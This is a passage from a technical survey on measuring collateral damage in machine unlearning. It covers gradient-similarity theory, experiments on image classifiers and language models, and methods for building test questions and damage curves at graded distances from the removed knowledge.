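The inner products can be estimated without storing a gradient for every test question, which would take seven billion numbers per question for a model with seven billion weights. It is enough to copy the model, take one small ascent step on f with step size η, and measure the loss on all the test questions again. The change in loss on each question, divided by η, is approximately the inner product for that question.

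A damage curve plotted against gradient similarity has an axis that differs from model to model, unlike one plotted against a distance taken from outside records. Gradient similarity is also partly circular, since it uses the damage after one step to predict the damage after hundreds. It is therefore more useful alongside an outside distance than as a replacement for one. A later section covers a test of gradient similarity in the removal of private data.

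Similarity between the model's internal representations is a cheaper substitute. In a single layer, and for a single token, the gradient for the weights combines the incoming activations h with an error signal e that comes back from the output. The inner product for two examples is then

(h(q) · h(f)) × (e(q) · e(f)).

Two examples with nearly perpendicular representations barely affect each other through that layer. Examples with similar representations usually do affect each other, but the effect also depends on their errors. If the errors for f and q point in opposite directions, making the model worse on f makes it better on q.

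### Damage relative to a retrained model

*Forgetting Has Neighbors* (Dolgova and Stich, 2026) follows this effect through many steps for two simple kinds of model. It measures damage against a model retrained from scratch without the forget examples, whereas the knowledge-delta uses the original model as its baseline. Retraining without any influenza texts might make a model slightly worse on rhinovirus, and a perfect unlearning method would reproduce that loss. Unlike the knowledge-delta, the comparison with retraining doesn't count this loss as collateral damage, but retraining is practical only for small models.

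A linear regression model predicts a number by taking the inner product of an example's feature vector x and the weights. Dolgova and Stich assume Gaussian features, more examples than features, and data that follow a linear rule plus independent Gaussian noise with variance σ². The original and retrained models are exact least-squares fits, and the forget set is a single example.

Write s for the inner product of the feature vectors of q and f. Each step of gradient ascent adds 2ηs times the current error on f to the error on q. Squaring the new error on q gives three terms: the old squared error, a cross term proportional to s times both errors, and a term proportional to s² times the squared error on f. The cross term is the first-order effect from the derivation above. In a least-squares fit to n examples, the errors on two different examples are almost uncorrelated, so on average the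 cross term shrinks to the order of 1/n. The squared term remains, and after T steps

excess squared error on q ≈ s² c σ², with c = (((1 + 2η|x_f|²)^T − 1) / |x_f|²)².

The factor c is the same for every q, so only s² distinguishes one retained example from another. For vectors of length 1, s is the cosine similarity. The table gives the results for a step size of 0.05.

| Similarity to f | Relative damage | Excess after 10 steps | Excess after 20 steps |
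|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 2.06 σ² | 26.6 σ² |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.64 σ² | 8.2 σ² |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.03 σ² | 0.33 σ² |

Running longer multiplies every entry by about 13 without changing the ratios. Since σ² is roughly the model's normal squared error, the error on the example at similarity 0.1 goes from negligibly above normal to about a third above normal. A curve may therefore be steep in relative terms even when damage far from the target is large enough to matter.

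Damage probably doesn't scale with the square of similarity in language models. They train on log loss, where the errors on two correct answers often have the same sign. When they do, the cross term doesn't average out. If that term dominates, damage is proportional to similarity, and the example at 0.1 takes 10% of the damage at f rather than 1%.

Dolgova and Stich also study random labelling, which replaces the labels of the forget examples with fresh coin flips at every step. Here they use logistic regression with two classes, where the inner product of x and the weights is a score, the logit, that a fixed formula turns into a probability. They assume at least as many features as examples, no example that is a combination of the others, and original and retrained models that match their target logits exactly. Without weight decay (a routine shrinking of all weights during training), the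 logit of a retained example q then differs from its value under retraining by

a₁ × (change in the logit of f₁) + a₂ × (change in the logit of f₂) + …

The coefficients a₁, a₂ and so on come from projecting q onto the span of the forget examples, which is the set of all vectors made by scaling and adding those examples. With one forget example f and vectors of length 1, the only coefficient is the cosine similarity between q and f. If the logit of f falls from 4 to 1, the logit of a retained example with similarity 0.9 falls by 2.7, and the logit of one with similarity 0.1 falls by 0.3.

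Having several forget examples can increase the damage to topics that lie between them. Suppose the forget vectors are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and a retained example is at (0.7, 0.7, 0.14). Its similarity to each forget vector is 0.7, but it lies almost entirely in their span, with both coefficients equal to 0.7. If both forget logits fall by 3, the retained example's logit falls by 0.7 × 3 + 0.7 × 3 = 4.2, more than either of them. The centroid distance, which puts a topic midway between two removed subjects at distance 0, may therefore be more accurate for such topics than it seems, while the distance to the nearest removed item would understate their risk of damage.

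Many methods add training on retained data to repair the damage. Dolgova and Stich show that this training can fully repair the damage on the retained data and still leave errors on similar data. They assume that training uses every retained example and runs to convergence, that weight decay is vanishingly small, and that the retrained model has the smallest weights that fit its data.

A two-dimensional example shows how removal can harm related knowledge. Suppose the only retained example is r = (1, 0), with a logit of 2, and the forget example is f = (0.6, 0.8). The smallest weights that fit r are (2, 0), so the retrained model gives f a logit of 1.2. Unlearning with random labels pulls f's logit towards 0 on average, while training on r keeps r's logit at 2. The weights that satisfy both are (2, −1.5). The unlearned and retrained models still give r the same logit, but a new question at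 (0.71, 0.71) gets a logit of 0.35 instead of 1.41, which lowers the probability from 80% to 59%. A damage curve therefore needs questions that the unlearning method never trained on.

### Tests on image classifiers

Dolgova and Stich tested these ideas on image classifiers. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, they removed the digit 9 with 120 steps of gradient ascent or 300 steps of random labelling, and averaged the results over ten repeats. The digits closest to 9 in the model's internal representations lost the most accuracy relative to retraining, though this trend is based on only the nine remaining digits.

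CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, allows a finer test. Dolgova and Stich removed half of the training images of couches from a ResNet-56 network and averaged the results over five runs. The table gives percent accuracy. Influence unlearning uses the shape of the loss to estimate how the weights would differ without the forget set, and the local teacher is their own method.

| Model | All test images | Retained training couches | Test couches |
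|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 72.1 | 99.7 | 49.6 |
| Gradient ascent | 69.6 | 66.6 | 31.0 |
| Influence unlearning | 71.5 | 74.6 | 32.0 |
| Random labels | 67.9 | 88.2 | 50.2 |
| Local teacher | 70.8 | 97.4 | 43.0 |

Influence unlearning scored only 0.6 points below retraining on the whole test set, but 17.6 points below on test couches. Gradient ascent showed the same pattern on five more classes, from apples to sharks. Across all six classes, it scored 19 to 31 points below retraining on test images of the affected class and 2.4 to 4.6 points below on the whole test set.

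Random labelling is an exception. It matched retraining on test couches but fell 4.2 points short overall, so much of its damage must have been in other classes. Even for gradient ascent, couches account for little of the overall 2.5-point shortfall. They are 1% of the test images, so their 18.6-point shortfall contributes only 0.2 points. Dolgova and Stich also sorted all images by similarity to the removed ones and found the largest deviations from retraining at high similarity. Together these results suggest that damage peaks near the target, with a smaller loss spread over many classes.

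Retraining on CIFAR-100 also shows what successful removal would look like. The retrained model still recognized 47.4% of the deleted couches because it had seen other couches. Random labels push the model away from this behaviour, and the error spreads to nearby images. The local teacher, a small network trained only on the 1,000 retained images most similar to the deleted ones, replaces the random labels with its own predictions. The unlearned model then recognized 53.4% of the deleted couches. When Dolgova and Stich trained the teacher on the least similar images instead, the figure fell to 15.9%, and accuracy on test couches dropped from 43.0% to 37.8%. The damage near a target therefore depends partly on the labels a method gives the deleted images.

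To decide how many neighbours the teacher needs, they take a single step of gradient ascent on a copy of the model and record the drop in accuracy at each level of similarity. This is the one-step test described above, with accuracy in place of loss. It needs no retraining and would also work on a language model.

### Closeness to the forget set in a language model

Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *What Should LLMs Forget*, found the same tendency in text. They unlearn by reinforcement learning, rewarding the model for answers it writes. On forget questions, the model loses a point for words that reveal the removed fact and gains one for words of refusal. The signs are reversed on retained questions. Their main experiments use Llama-3-8B-Instruct on RWKU, the benchmark of real-world entities that includes questions about each target's neighbours.

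The study compared the model's answers before and after unlearning using ROUGE-L, which scores two texts by the longest sequence of words they share in the same order. Scores fell more for retained samples that were closer to the forget set in the model's internal representations. ROUGE-L also drops when the model gives a correct answer in different words, so some of the decline may be rephrasing rather than lost knowledge.

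Xu and colleagues measure closeness with the Mahalanobis distance, which scales each direction by how much the forget set itself varies in it:

distance = √((h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)),

where h is the representation of the retained sample, and μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the forget representations. A sample 2 units from the mean has distance 1 in a direction where the forget set has a standard deviation of 2, and distance 4 where the standard deviation is 0.5. They preferred this measure to Euclidean and cosine distance because it best separated forget samples from retained ones. The best measure for telling the two groups apart needn't be the best predictor of damage, however.

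Distances taken from the model could drift as unlearning changes it. Xu and colleagues checked this on part of RWKU and found that the distances changed by 1.1% on average. The ranking of retained samples stayed almost identical, with a rank correlation of 0.998. For this method, at least, computing distances once, before training, is enough. Methods that deliberately disturb representations, such as RMU, would need a separate check.

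They then used the distances to decide which retained samples to train on more often. They rank the samples from nearest to farthest and give each the sampling weight

w = 1 + β × max(0, 1 − rank / m),

where m is the number of samples that count as neighbours and β sets the strength of the preference. With β = 3 and 1,000 retained samples, of which the nearest 100 count as neighbours, the nearest sample gets a weight of almost 4, the fiftieth gets 2.5, and everything from the hundredth on gets 1.

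Xu and colleagues tested this sampling with PPO and GRPO, two standard reinforcement learning algorithms. Before unlearning, the model scored 87.6 on neighbours and 76.9 on forget questions. Unlearning should lower the forget score while keeping the neighbour score as high as possible.

| Algorithm and sampling | Neighbours | Forget questions |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, uniform | 61.6 | 24.0 |
| PPO, favouring near samples | 67.7 | 23.7 |
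| GRPO, uniform | 65.3 | 22.1 |
| GRPO, favouring near samples | 71.1 | 22.6 |

The neighbours regained about 6 points with almost no reduction in forgetting, as one would expect if retained texts mainly protect knowledge close to them. They still ended 16 to 20 points below the original model. MMLU accuracy stayed within half a point of its starting value of 63.3, so most of the measured loss of knowledge was near the targets.

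### Changing the model and keeping the texts

In all these experiments, items closer to the target also differ from distant ones in subject, wording and difficulty, so the pattern alone doesn't prove that shared structure causes the damage. Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, avoid this problem by changing the model while keeping the texts and unlearning methods fixed. They trained six language models, each with 254 million parameters, on the same 3.7 billion or so tokens of English Wikipedia text, so that biology shares less structure with other subjects from one model to the next.

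Selective gradient masking, the training method used here, reserves a few weights in every layer for biology. Biology articles update only those weights. For a random tenth of the other articles, the model runs without the reserved weights, and the remaining articles update all the weights as usual. The six models used masking for the last 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100% of their training steps. Three measures of overlap between internal representations confirmed that more masking separated biology further from the rest, with the biggest jump between 40% and 60%.

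Wybitul and colleagues then removed biology from each model in three ways. Weighted gradient ascent concentrates on the words the model predicts most confidently and also trains on retained text. Weight divergence regularization trains on retained text while pushing the weights away from their starting values. The third was RMU. They made their comparisons at equal forgetting, when the loss on biology had risen by 0.4, which multiplies perplexity by about 1.5.

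Under weighted gradient ascent and RMU, the most separated models lost about a quarter as much on retained subjects as the model without masking. Under weight divergence, the loss was smaller by a factor of 1.3, and the error ranges overlapped. Weight divergence has no term that refers to biology text, which might explain why separating biology made less difference. The fourfold difference under RMU is between very small losses, and the model with 20% masking did about as well as the most separated ones.

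They also tested medicine, chemistry and earth science, which are closer to biology and weren't used in training by any unlearning method. The models lost more knowledge of these subjects than of the distant ones. Under weighted gradient ascent, the model without masking again lost about four times as much as the most separated models. Weight divergence ranked the models in the same order, though with overlapping errors, and RMU produced no clear order. Medicine is equally close to biology in meaning for all six models, so a fourfold difference in damage must come from the models. A curve of damage against semantic distance therefore describes a particular model, and its height or slope may not carry over to another.

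Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that masking may change more than the overlap between subjects. It also gathers biology knowledge into a small group of weights, so the benefit could come from where the knowledge is stored rather than from reduced overlap. The two explanations are nearly the same in the gradient calculation, because subjects that use different weights have gradients with a small inner product. A more practical limitation is that the models are tiny by current standards, and there was only one trained model at each level of masking, although each unlearning run had five repeats.

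*Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026) provides similar evidence. It adds a training term that pushes forget and retain representations apart. The term also helped when used in a separate stage before ordinary unlearning, even though that stage had no forgetting objective. But that stage alone reduced a measure of extractable forget text from 0.89 to 0.43, so it did some of the forgetting itself. Over four successive requests to remove news articles, a variant of NPO lost 37.1% of retained knowledge without the term and 3.0% with it. Forgetting also weakened from one request to the next with the term, which may explain some of the difference.

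### Damage far from the target

Measured damage curves for language models often level off above zero, even though unrelated items should lose almost nothing if damage depends only on overlap with the forget set. One possible cause is a direction that all of a model's representations share. If this direction adds 0.3 to the similarity of any two texts, a text that has nothing else in common with the target still has a similarity of 0.3 to it. Its damage would be 9% of the target's under the squared rule, and 30% if damage is proportional to similarity. The curve would fall steeply near the target and then flatten at that level.

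The experiments above don't test this conjecture. It is somewhat plausible because internal representations do crowd together. In the data of Dahal and colleagues, even the least similar quarter of retained facts had an average similarity of 0.48 to the removed ones, although those facts also shared a subject. A direct test would estimate the common direction by averaging representations over many varied texts, then block the unlearning update from acting along it. If the conjecture is right, the floor of damage far from the target should drop, while most of the damage near the target remains.

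Weight decay is another possible cause of the floor, and it already appears in Dolgova and Stich's result for random labels. It shrinks every logit by the same proportion, however similar the example is to the forget set. With two classes, this lowers the model's confidence but never changes which class it predicts, so the floor would appear in measures based on probability but not in accuracy.

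## Writing test questions at every distance

A damage curve can have a false slope even when every distance is correct, because the questions at one distance may be harder, more obscure or differently worded than those at another. Most of the work of building a test goes into preventing this. The researcher names the targets, retrieves their neighbours, extracts facts about each neighbour, writes questions from the facts, filters them, has people check a sample, and sets the bins before looking at any results. Rinberg and colleagues published their prompts and the counts from most of these steps, so their dataset is a good running example.

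### From targets to questions

Rinberg and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4, a language model from Anthropic, to draw their 584 targets from WMDP's biology questions. Targets drawn from test questions may include some that the unlearning run never covered, because most unlearning methods train on a collection of texts rather than on the questions themselves.

*SHRED* (2026) checked how well WMDP's questions match the texts supplied for forgetting by searching those texts for long words from each correct answer. It found at least one such word for 92.9% of the biology questions but only 46.1% of the cybersecurity questions, and many of the matches were coincidences. If the forget texts don't cover a target, the zero point of its curve is in the wrong place. Choosing the targets from the forget texts avoids this.

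Retrieval then supplies 1,000 Wikipedia articles per target, and the main decision is how many of them to use. Rinberg and colleagues used them all, which took 352,961 different questions. A far smaller test can still cover the whole range of distances. For their parallel set on 100 familiar topics, they wrote 5,685 questions at only 13 ranks between 1 and 1,000.

Claude then extracted five to ten important facts from each article. Writing questions from a short list of facts, rather than directly from the article, gives each question a source that a person can check. The most common problem is that a fact from an article on a distant topic is really about the target. An article on herd immunity might use influenza as its example, and a question based on that example would test knowledge of influenza but be placed several hundred ranks too far from it. Searching the distant questions for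 the names of targets and their closest neighbours would catch most of these misplaced questions.

The model then wrote five questions per topic, each with four answer choices, generating the wrong choices in the same step. Generated choices often give the answer away. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) examined 28 cybersecurity questions from WMDP after an attempt to restore the removed knowledge. The correct answer was the longest choice in 52% of the 21 questions on which accuracy rose, compared with 14% of the other seven. The sample is tiny, but the worry is reasonable, because a model that picks the longest choice can still answer correctly after losing the knowledge. A simple test is to show a model the choices without the question. If it scores well above 25% in some bin, that bin needs new choices.

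A model can also guess the correct answer from its position. In Rinberg and colleagues' dataset the correct answer is B in 37.6% of the questions and C in 44.1%, but A in only 10.2% and D in 8.1%. A model that always picked C would therefore score 44.1% while knowing nothing. Rinberg and colleagues argue that this doesn't affect differences between two models, because both answer the same questions. That holds as long as both models guess in the same way. For example, if the original model knows 60% of the answers, the unlearned model knows 50%, and both guess evenly on the rest, they score 70% and 62.5%, a loss of 7.5 points. If the unlearned model instead guesses C every time, it scores 72%, which is higher than the original. If it guesses A every time, it scores 55%, and the apparent loss doubles to about 15 points.

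Unlearning can change how a model chooses answers. *Leak@k* (2025) added a fifth choice, "Sorry, I don't know the answer", to the WMDP biology questions. The original model chose it 12.4% of the time, compared with 62.5% after RMU and 94.2% after NPO. The RMU model's remaining choices were split about evenly among the four letters, which is some evidence that it didn't favor a particular letter. But shuffling the choices before scoring is easy and removes the need to rely on that evidence.

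### Filtering and checking with people

Rinberg and colleagues' filter removed only 9,140 of 2,729,960 rows, where a row is one question at one distance. Of the removed rows, 5,852 were refusals by the model, 3,253 referred to Wikipedia itself, and the rest came from missing pages. The remaining rows cover the distance axis very evenly, with roughly 2,600–2,750 questions at each rank. Many of these questions appear at more than one rank.

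This filter catches failed generation, but not guessable questions or questions that repeat the forget set. A language model is most likely to refuse to write questions near a dangerous target, so dropping its refusals could leave the nearest bins with milder topics than they should have. The removals are therefore worth counting separately for each bin.

Rinberg and colleagues checked what was left with four experiments on Mechanical Turk. One was the topic-ranking test described earlier. In another, workers answered the generated questions, half of them with the extracted facts on the screen and half without. In the other two, workers matched article excerpts to topic names and questions to the target topics, choosing from four names each time. The table gives percentages of answers.

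| Check | Biology | Familiar topics |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, facts shown | 75.8 | 71.0 |
| Correct, facts hidden | 47.6 | 46.3 |
| "Don't know", facts shown | 2.6 | 1.3 |
| "Don't know", facts hidden | 26.8 | 24.6 |
| Article matched to its topic | 85.2 | 90.1 |
| Question matched to its target | 95.8 | 84.6 |

Showing workers the facts raised accuracy by 25–28 points, so the questions do depend on them. But workers who could see the facts still missed about a quarter of the questions. They were paid five cents a task, so some of these errors must come from haste, and others may come from questions with two defensible answers or none. The experiment can't separate the two causes. With the facts hidden, workers who chose to answer were right 61–65% of the time, which suggests that many questions are either common knowledge or guessable. A language model had also already classed the biology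 questions in this test as easy, so the result is little evidence about the specialist questions that probably fill much of the space near a target.

Rinberg and colleagues report that accuracy stayed stable across distance. This is the most important property for a curve, but their test was weak. It spread 250 questions over eight bins and two conditions, leaving about 16 questions and 47 answers for each combination. The margin of error on each figure is at least 12 points, so the test could easily miss a ten-point difference in quality between two bins.

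Workers matched articles to names well, even though the wrong names came from the same neighbourhood, 100 to 250 ranks away. Since they saw the article and not the extracted facts, this supports the topic labels but doesn't test the facts. It would be useful to have specialists mark a few hundred questions from the nearest and farthest bins, mixed together, without knowing which bin each one came from.

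### Making the bins comparable

Choosing bin edges after seeing the results can make a curve look smoother or steeper than it is. The researcher can safely look at the original model's scores before setting the edges, because those scores contain no information about damage, and needs them to make the bins comparable.

The original model's accuracy has to be similar in every bin, because a model can only lose what it knows. Suppose it scores 85% near the target and 55% far away on four-choice questions. If it guesses at random when it doesn't know, it knows 80% of the near answers and 40% of the far ones. If unlearning then erases a fifth of its knowledge in both bins, the scores fall to 73% and 49%. The loss is 12 points near the target and 6 points far away, even though distance had no effect. Dividing each loss by the original model's margin over guessing (60 points and 30 points) gives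 20% in both bins. Sampling questions so that the original model scores the same in each bin is better, since it doesn't assume that knowledge disappears in proportion to how much the model knew.

If we keep only the questions that the original model answers correctly, we also keep some lucky guesses, which make up a larger share of the correct answers where the model knows less. In the example, 6% of the correct near answers and 27% of the correct far answers are guesses. A second model with the same knowledge that guessed afresh would appear to lose 4% of the near questions and 20% of the far ones. Asking each question with the correct answer in each of the four positions, and keeping it only if the model is right every time, removes nearly all the lucky guesses.

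Two bins of questions can have equal accuracy but differ in difficulty. A model may give one correct answer a probability of 0.99 and another 0.40, and unlearning can much more easily turn the second into a wrong answer. Comparing the average probability of the correct answer in each bin shows this difference, and so does testing a few unrelated models on the same questions. Rinberg and colleagues saw accuracy rise and fall at the same ranks under every unlearning method and attributed this to the questions. Subtracting the original model's score removes much of this pattern, but some remains if unlearning also lowers accuracy more on hard questions.

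Question format is the easiest thing to hold constant, and Paul and colleagues' results on cited papers show how much trouble a changing mix of formats can cause. The format also changes, less obviously, if the first point on a curve comes from WMDP's own questions and the others come from generated ones. Rinberg and colleagues' dataset has 2,466 generated questions about the target topics, which make a fairer first point.

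The scoring rule is also part of the format. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) compares scoring a model on its most probable answer letter with scoring it on its most probable answer text. After further fine-tuning, an unlearned model recovered its original accuracy when scored by letter but not when scored by text. Either rule can be used for a curve, but it has to be the same in every bin. Questions without choices avoid the problem, but some questions, such as "Which of these is true?", make no sense without them. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) used OpenAI's o3 model to pick out the WMDP biology questions that also work without choices, and the same sorting could be done at every distance.

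Topics at different distances also need to be matched on popularity, which may itself affect damage, because articles near a specialist target are often little read. Suppose that unlearning lowers scores by 4 points on famous topics and 10 on obscure ones, at any distance. If 30% of the near topics and 70% of the far ones are famous, average damage falls from 8.2 points near the target to 5.8 far from it, even though distance has no effect. Sorting topics by page views and weighting famous and obscure ones equally in each bin gives an average of 7 points in both. This requires both kinds of topic in each bin, so if no famous article lies near the target, the comparison has to leave out the famous articles far away too.

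### Marking what should be forgotten

Some near questions should become harder after unlearning, and counting them as damage would penalize a method for succeeding. Rinberg and colleagues deliberately leave users to decide which questions these are, and their dataset doesn't label them. Comparing against retraining, as Dolgova and Stich do, would identify them, but this is impractical for a large model, so people have to judge each question individually.

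A practical first test is whether the forget set contains the answer. In *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, Ko, Just and colleagues (2025) built 1,000 harmless questions around keywords from WMDP's biology texts, then had GPT-4o mini remove invalid questions and any whose answer a forget text supports. Only 105 questions survived. They attribute this to the texts, which are research papers full of ordinary biology. The test may be too strict, because a developer who supplies a paper on virology doesn't necessarily want the model to lose everything in it. Applying it strictly would also leave the nearest bins almost empty.

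A question can also belong with the material to remove even if it is absent from the forget set, because the model can infer a removed fact from its answer. Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do LLMs Really Forget?* that a removed fact may persist through facts correlated with it.

Before unlearning, it seems best to label each near question "should go", "should stay" or "disputed". Labels on whole topics are too coarse, since an article on avian influenza may support one question about poultry farming and another about knowledge the developer wants removed. Two people who know the purpose of the removal can label the questions independently and report how often they agree.

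The damage curve should include only questions about knowledge the model should keep. Suppose the nearest bin has 200 questions, and scores fall by 40 points on the 60 that test knowledge meant to be removed and by 10 points on the other 140. The average drop across the bin is 19 points, but the collateral damage is 10. Computing the curve twice, with the disputed questions counted first as damage and then as intended removal, gives a range at each distance. A wide range means the developer hasn't yet decided what to remove.

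### Scoring passages by perplexity

A researcher can avoid writing questions by measuring how much worse the model predicts ordinary text. Su, Shah and Le (2026), in *PreUnlearn*, embedded Wikipedia passages and sorted them into ten subject clusters. They drew 100 forget sets of 50 passages each and computed the perplexity ratio on the forget set, on other passages from the same cluster, and on the other nine clusters. With this method, any passage can serve as a test item, the model has no answer choices to guess from, and researchers can detect changes too small to flip an answer. However, they discarded the passages that fitted no cluster. Many of these probably lie between two subjects and would provide data at intermediate distances.

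To see whether perplexity tracks knowledge, Su and colleagues also wrote multiple-choice questions from the passages and tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on them before and after gradient ascent.

| Passages | Perplexity ratio | Accuracy loss, points |
|---|---|---|
| Forget set | 4.97 | 9.3 |
| Same cluster | 3.49 | 3.6 |
| Other clusters | 2.31 | 2.9 |

Both measures put the three groups in the same order, but damage declines differently with distance. The logarithm of the perplexity ratio, which is the rise in average loss per token, was 78% as large for the same cluster as for the forget set and 52% as large for the other clusters, a steady decline. Measured by accuracy, the damage was 39% and 31% of the forget set's, so it dropped sharply at first and then nearly leveled off. Su and colleagues stress that they tested a single model with a single method, and warn that perplexity can rise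 without much loss on tasks, or stay the same while answers become wrong.

One likely reason for the mismatch is that perplexity averages over every token. If one token in a 20-token sentence carries the fact, and its probability falls from 0.5 to 0.005 while nothing else changes, the perplexity ratio is only 1.26. A model that keeps the fact but becomes slightly worse at every token, including punctuation, can have the same ratio. Xu and colleagues found that unlearning changed predictions mainly at the tokens that express the removed fact, such as the title in an answer about a novelist's first book. Computing perplexity on those tokens alone would make it much closer to a test of knowledge, but someone would have to mark them, which is nearly as much work as writing questions.

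### Searching for failures

Both approaches so far fix the test items in advance, so they can miss damage that those items don't cover. Ko and colleagues instead search for what they call knowledge holes. These are well-formed questions, with answers outside the forget set, that the original model answers well and the unlearned model answers badly.

A language model wrote their first set of harmless questions around keywords from the forget texts, without using any model's answers. A harmful text containing the word "mix", for example, might lead to a question about cooking. For the second set, they trained a model by reinforcement learning to write questions that the unlearned model fails. A judge model gave the highest reward, 10, to valid questions that the unlearned model answered with gibberish, and other terms in the reward encouraged variety. They kept only questions with a reward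 of 10. After they filtered these and removed near-duplicates, 75 remained for the RMU model and 300 to 350 for each of the others.

Three methods removed harmful answers about subjects such as drugs and weapons from Mistral-7B, and RMU removed hazardous biology knowledge from Zephyr-7B. LLMU combines gradient ascent with training on mismatched answers and on retained data. The second method pairs gradient ascent with a penalty for changing the model's original output on retained text. A judge model scored each answer from 1 to 10. The table gives mean scores before and after unlearning, with the share of answers that scored 1 afterwards in brackets.

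| Method | Keyword questions | Searched questions | MMLU, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMU | 7.3 → 3.5 (38.5%) | 5.9 → 1.1 (89.4%) | 53.5 → 51.2 |
| Gradient ascent with penalty | 7.3 → 2.3 (75.2%) | 6.1 → 1.1 (89.4%) | 53.5 → 51.6 |
| NPO with retained data | 7.3 → 3.7 (31.7%) | 6.2 → 1.2 (82.3%) | 53.5 → 53.6 |
| RMU | 7.8 → 4.5 (45.7%) | 7.7 → 1.0 (98.7%) | 58.5 → 57.4 |

The keyword column is more worrying because no search was involved. MMLU scores barely changed, yet between a third and three quarters of the answers to harmless questions became worthless. The question format must be part of the explanation. A model can still pick the right letter when it can no longer write a coherent paragraph, and the RMU model produced nonsense when asked how virology relates to other sciences. A curve built only on multiple-choice questions would not show this damage, so some open questions in each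 bin are well worth the effort of judging the answers.

Ko and colleagues repeated the LLMU experiment, training all the weights and using three random seeds and three judges. Scores on the keyword questions dropped clearly with every judge, but less than in the original experiment. With the original judge, they fell from 7.3 to 5.2, and the second figure had a standard deviation of 2.1 points, so a single run is unreliable.

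The searched questions were selected because the unlearned model had already failed them, so the 98.7% in the searched column mostly shows that it fails them again and is not a rate of damage. Suppose unlearning breaks the model's answers to 1% of all possible questions at one distance and 50% at another. A search that collects 75 failures at each distance would produce a flat curve at 100%. Weighting can't correct this, because the search discards the questions that the model answered well, and nobody knows how likely the search was to propose each of the questions it kept. The searched scores also can't be used to rank unlearning methods, because each unlearned model gets its own questions.

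The reward also doesn't depend on the original model's answers. On the three Mistral runs, the original model averaged about 6 on the searched questions and 7.3 on the keyword questions, so some of the supposed holes were places where it was already weaker before the removal.

Training on the failures doesn't eliminate them either. Ko and colleagues added 600 questions found by search to the retain set used in training and ran LLMU again. The mean score on those questions rose only from 1.1 to 2.2, and new failures were as easy to find as before.

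Failures found by searching can still reveal subjects that a fixed test leaves out. For the three methods on Mistral, these failures covered food, folklore and entertainment, far from drugs and weapons. For RMU, they were mostly about viruses and vaccines. A researcher who sees the first pattern can add cooking and folklore to the next test's topics, then draw questions from them at random, whether or not any model is known to fail those questions.

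## Turning test scores into a damage curve

Testing the model before and after unlearning gives a researcher two results for each question. To draw a curve from these results, the researcher has to choose a unit of damage and a baseline, and both choices affect the curve's height.

### Units of damage

The simplest measure of damage is the drop in accuracy, in percentage points, but it detects damage only when the model's chosen answer changes. If the probability of the correct answer falls from 0.95 to 0.55, the model still gets the question right, so the measured damage is zero. Averaging the drop in probability across questions would count this one as a loss of 0.40. Dolgova and Stich plot both measures for their image classifiers at each level of similarity to the forget set.

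The perplexity ratio is the usual unit for plain text, but an ordinary average of ratios can mislead. If nine passages have a ratio of 1.1 and one has a ratio of 30, the average is 4.0, although nine of the ten barely changed. Averaging the logarithms and converting back gives 1.5. Su and colleagues found many passages with very large ratios after gradient ascent, so this difference matters in practice. The logarithm is also 0 when nothing changes, which suits the vertical axis of a damage curve.

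None of these units accounts for how much knowledge the method removed from the target. Su and colleagues therefore define a normalized ratio for a forget set F and a test set T:

ρ = log(perplexity after / perplexity before, on T) / log(perplexity after / perplexity before, on F).

A normalized ratio of 0 means that performance on the test set did not drop, 1 means that it dropped as much as on the forget set, and anything above 1 means that it dropped more. Suppose perplexity rises from 8 to 40 on the forget set, from 10 to 20 on a related subject, and from 10 to 10.5 on a distant one. The normalized ratios are log 2 / log 5 = 0.43 for the related subject and log 1.05 / log 5 = 0.03 for the distant one.

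The ratio becomes unstable when unlearning is weak. In Su and colleagues' experiments, NPO and UNDIAL raised perplexity on the forget set by only 5–65% on average. If perplexity rises by 5% on the forget set and 3% on a test set, the normalized ratio is 0.61. If the rise on the forget set were 4% or 6% instead, the ratio would be 0.75 or 0.51. Reporting the two logarithms alongside the ratio lets readers see when this is a problem.

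### The original model or a retrained one

Simple arithmetic links the original-model baseline of Rinberg and colleagues to the retrained baseline of Dolgova and Stich:

original − unlearned = (original − retrained) + (retrained − unlearned).

The first bracket is the accuracy lost by not training on the forget texts, and the second is the additional loss caused by the unlearning method. The table gives invented accuracies for the topics nearest the target under two methods.

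| Method | Original | Retrained | Unlearned | Loss from original | Loss from retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 62 | 55 | 15 | 7 |
| B | 70 | 62 | 66 | 4 | −4 |

The negative value for B may mean that the method left some of the target knowledge in place, since true removal would have lowered the score more. A retrained baseline is therefore good for judging how closely a method imitates removal. But someone who relies on the model for these topics loses all 15 points under A, whatever the cause, so the original model is the better baseline for a developer deciding whether to unlearn at all.

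A retrained baseline also depends on what the researcher leaves out of the retraining data. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on Wikipedia with two filters. The weak filter removed only biology articles, while the strict one also removed medicine, chemistry and earth science. A loss in chemistry counts as damage when measured against the weakly filtered model, but much of it would disappear when measured against the strictly filtered model, because that model wasn't trained on the chemistry articles.

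Retraining is also noisy. Over five runs, the accuracy of Dolgova and Stich's retrained networks on test images of couches had a standard deviation of 5.2 points. A curve based on a single retrained network could easily be several points too high or too low near the target.

When damage is measured against the original model, a curve of zero at every distance may be impossible. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026), which studies models that handle both images and text, distinguishes knowledge added by fine-tuning from knowledge acquired in pretraining. Restoring the model from before fine-tuning removes the added knowledge without damaging anything else. For pretrained knowledge, the paper proves that some loss of other knowledge is unavoidable, though only for models near the original and under certain assumptions. If the result carries over to text, zero damage is a reasonable ideal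 when removing TOFU's invented authors but probably not when removing virology.

### Questions at several distances

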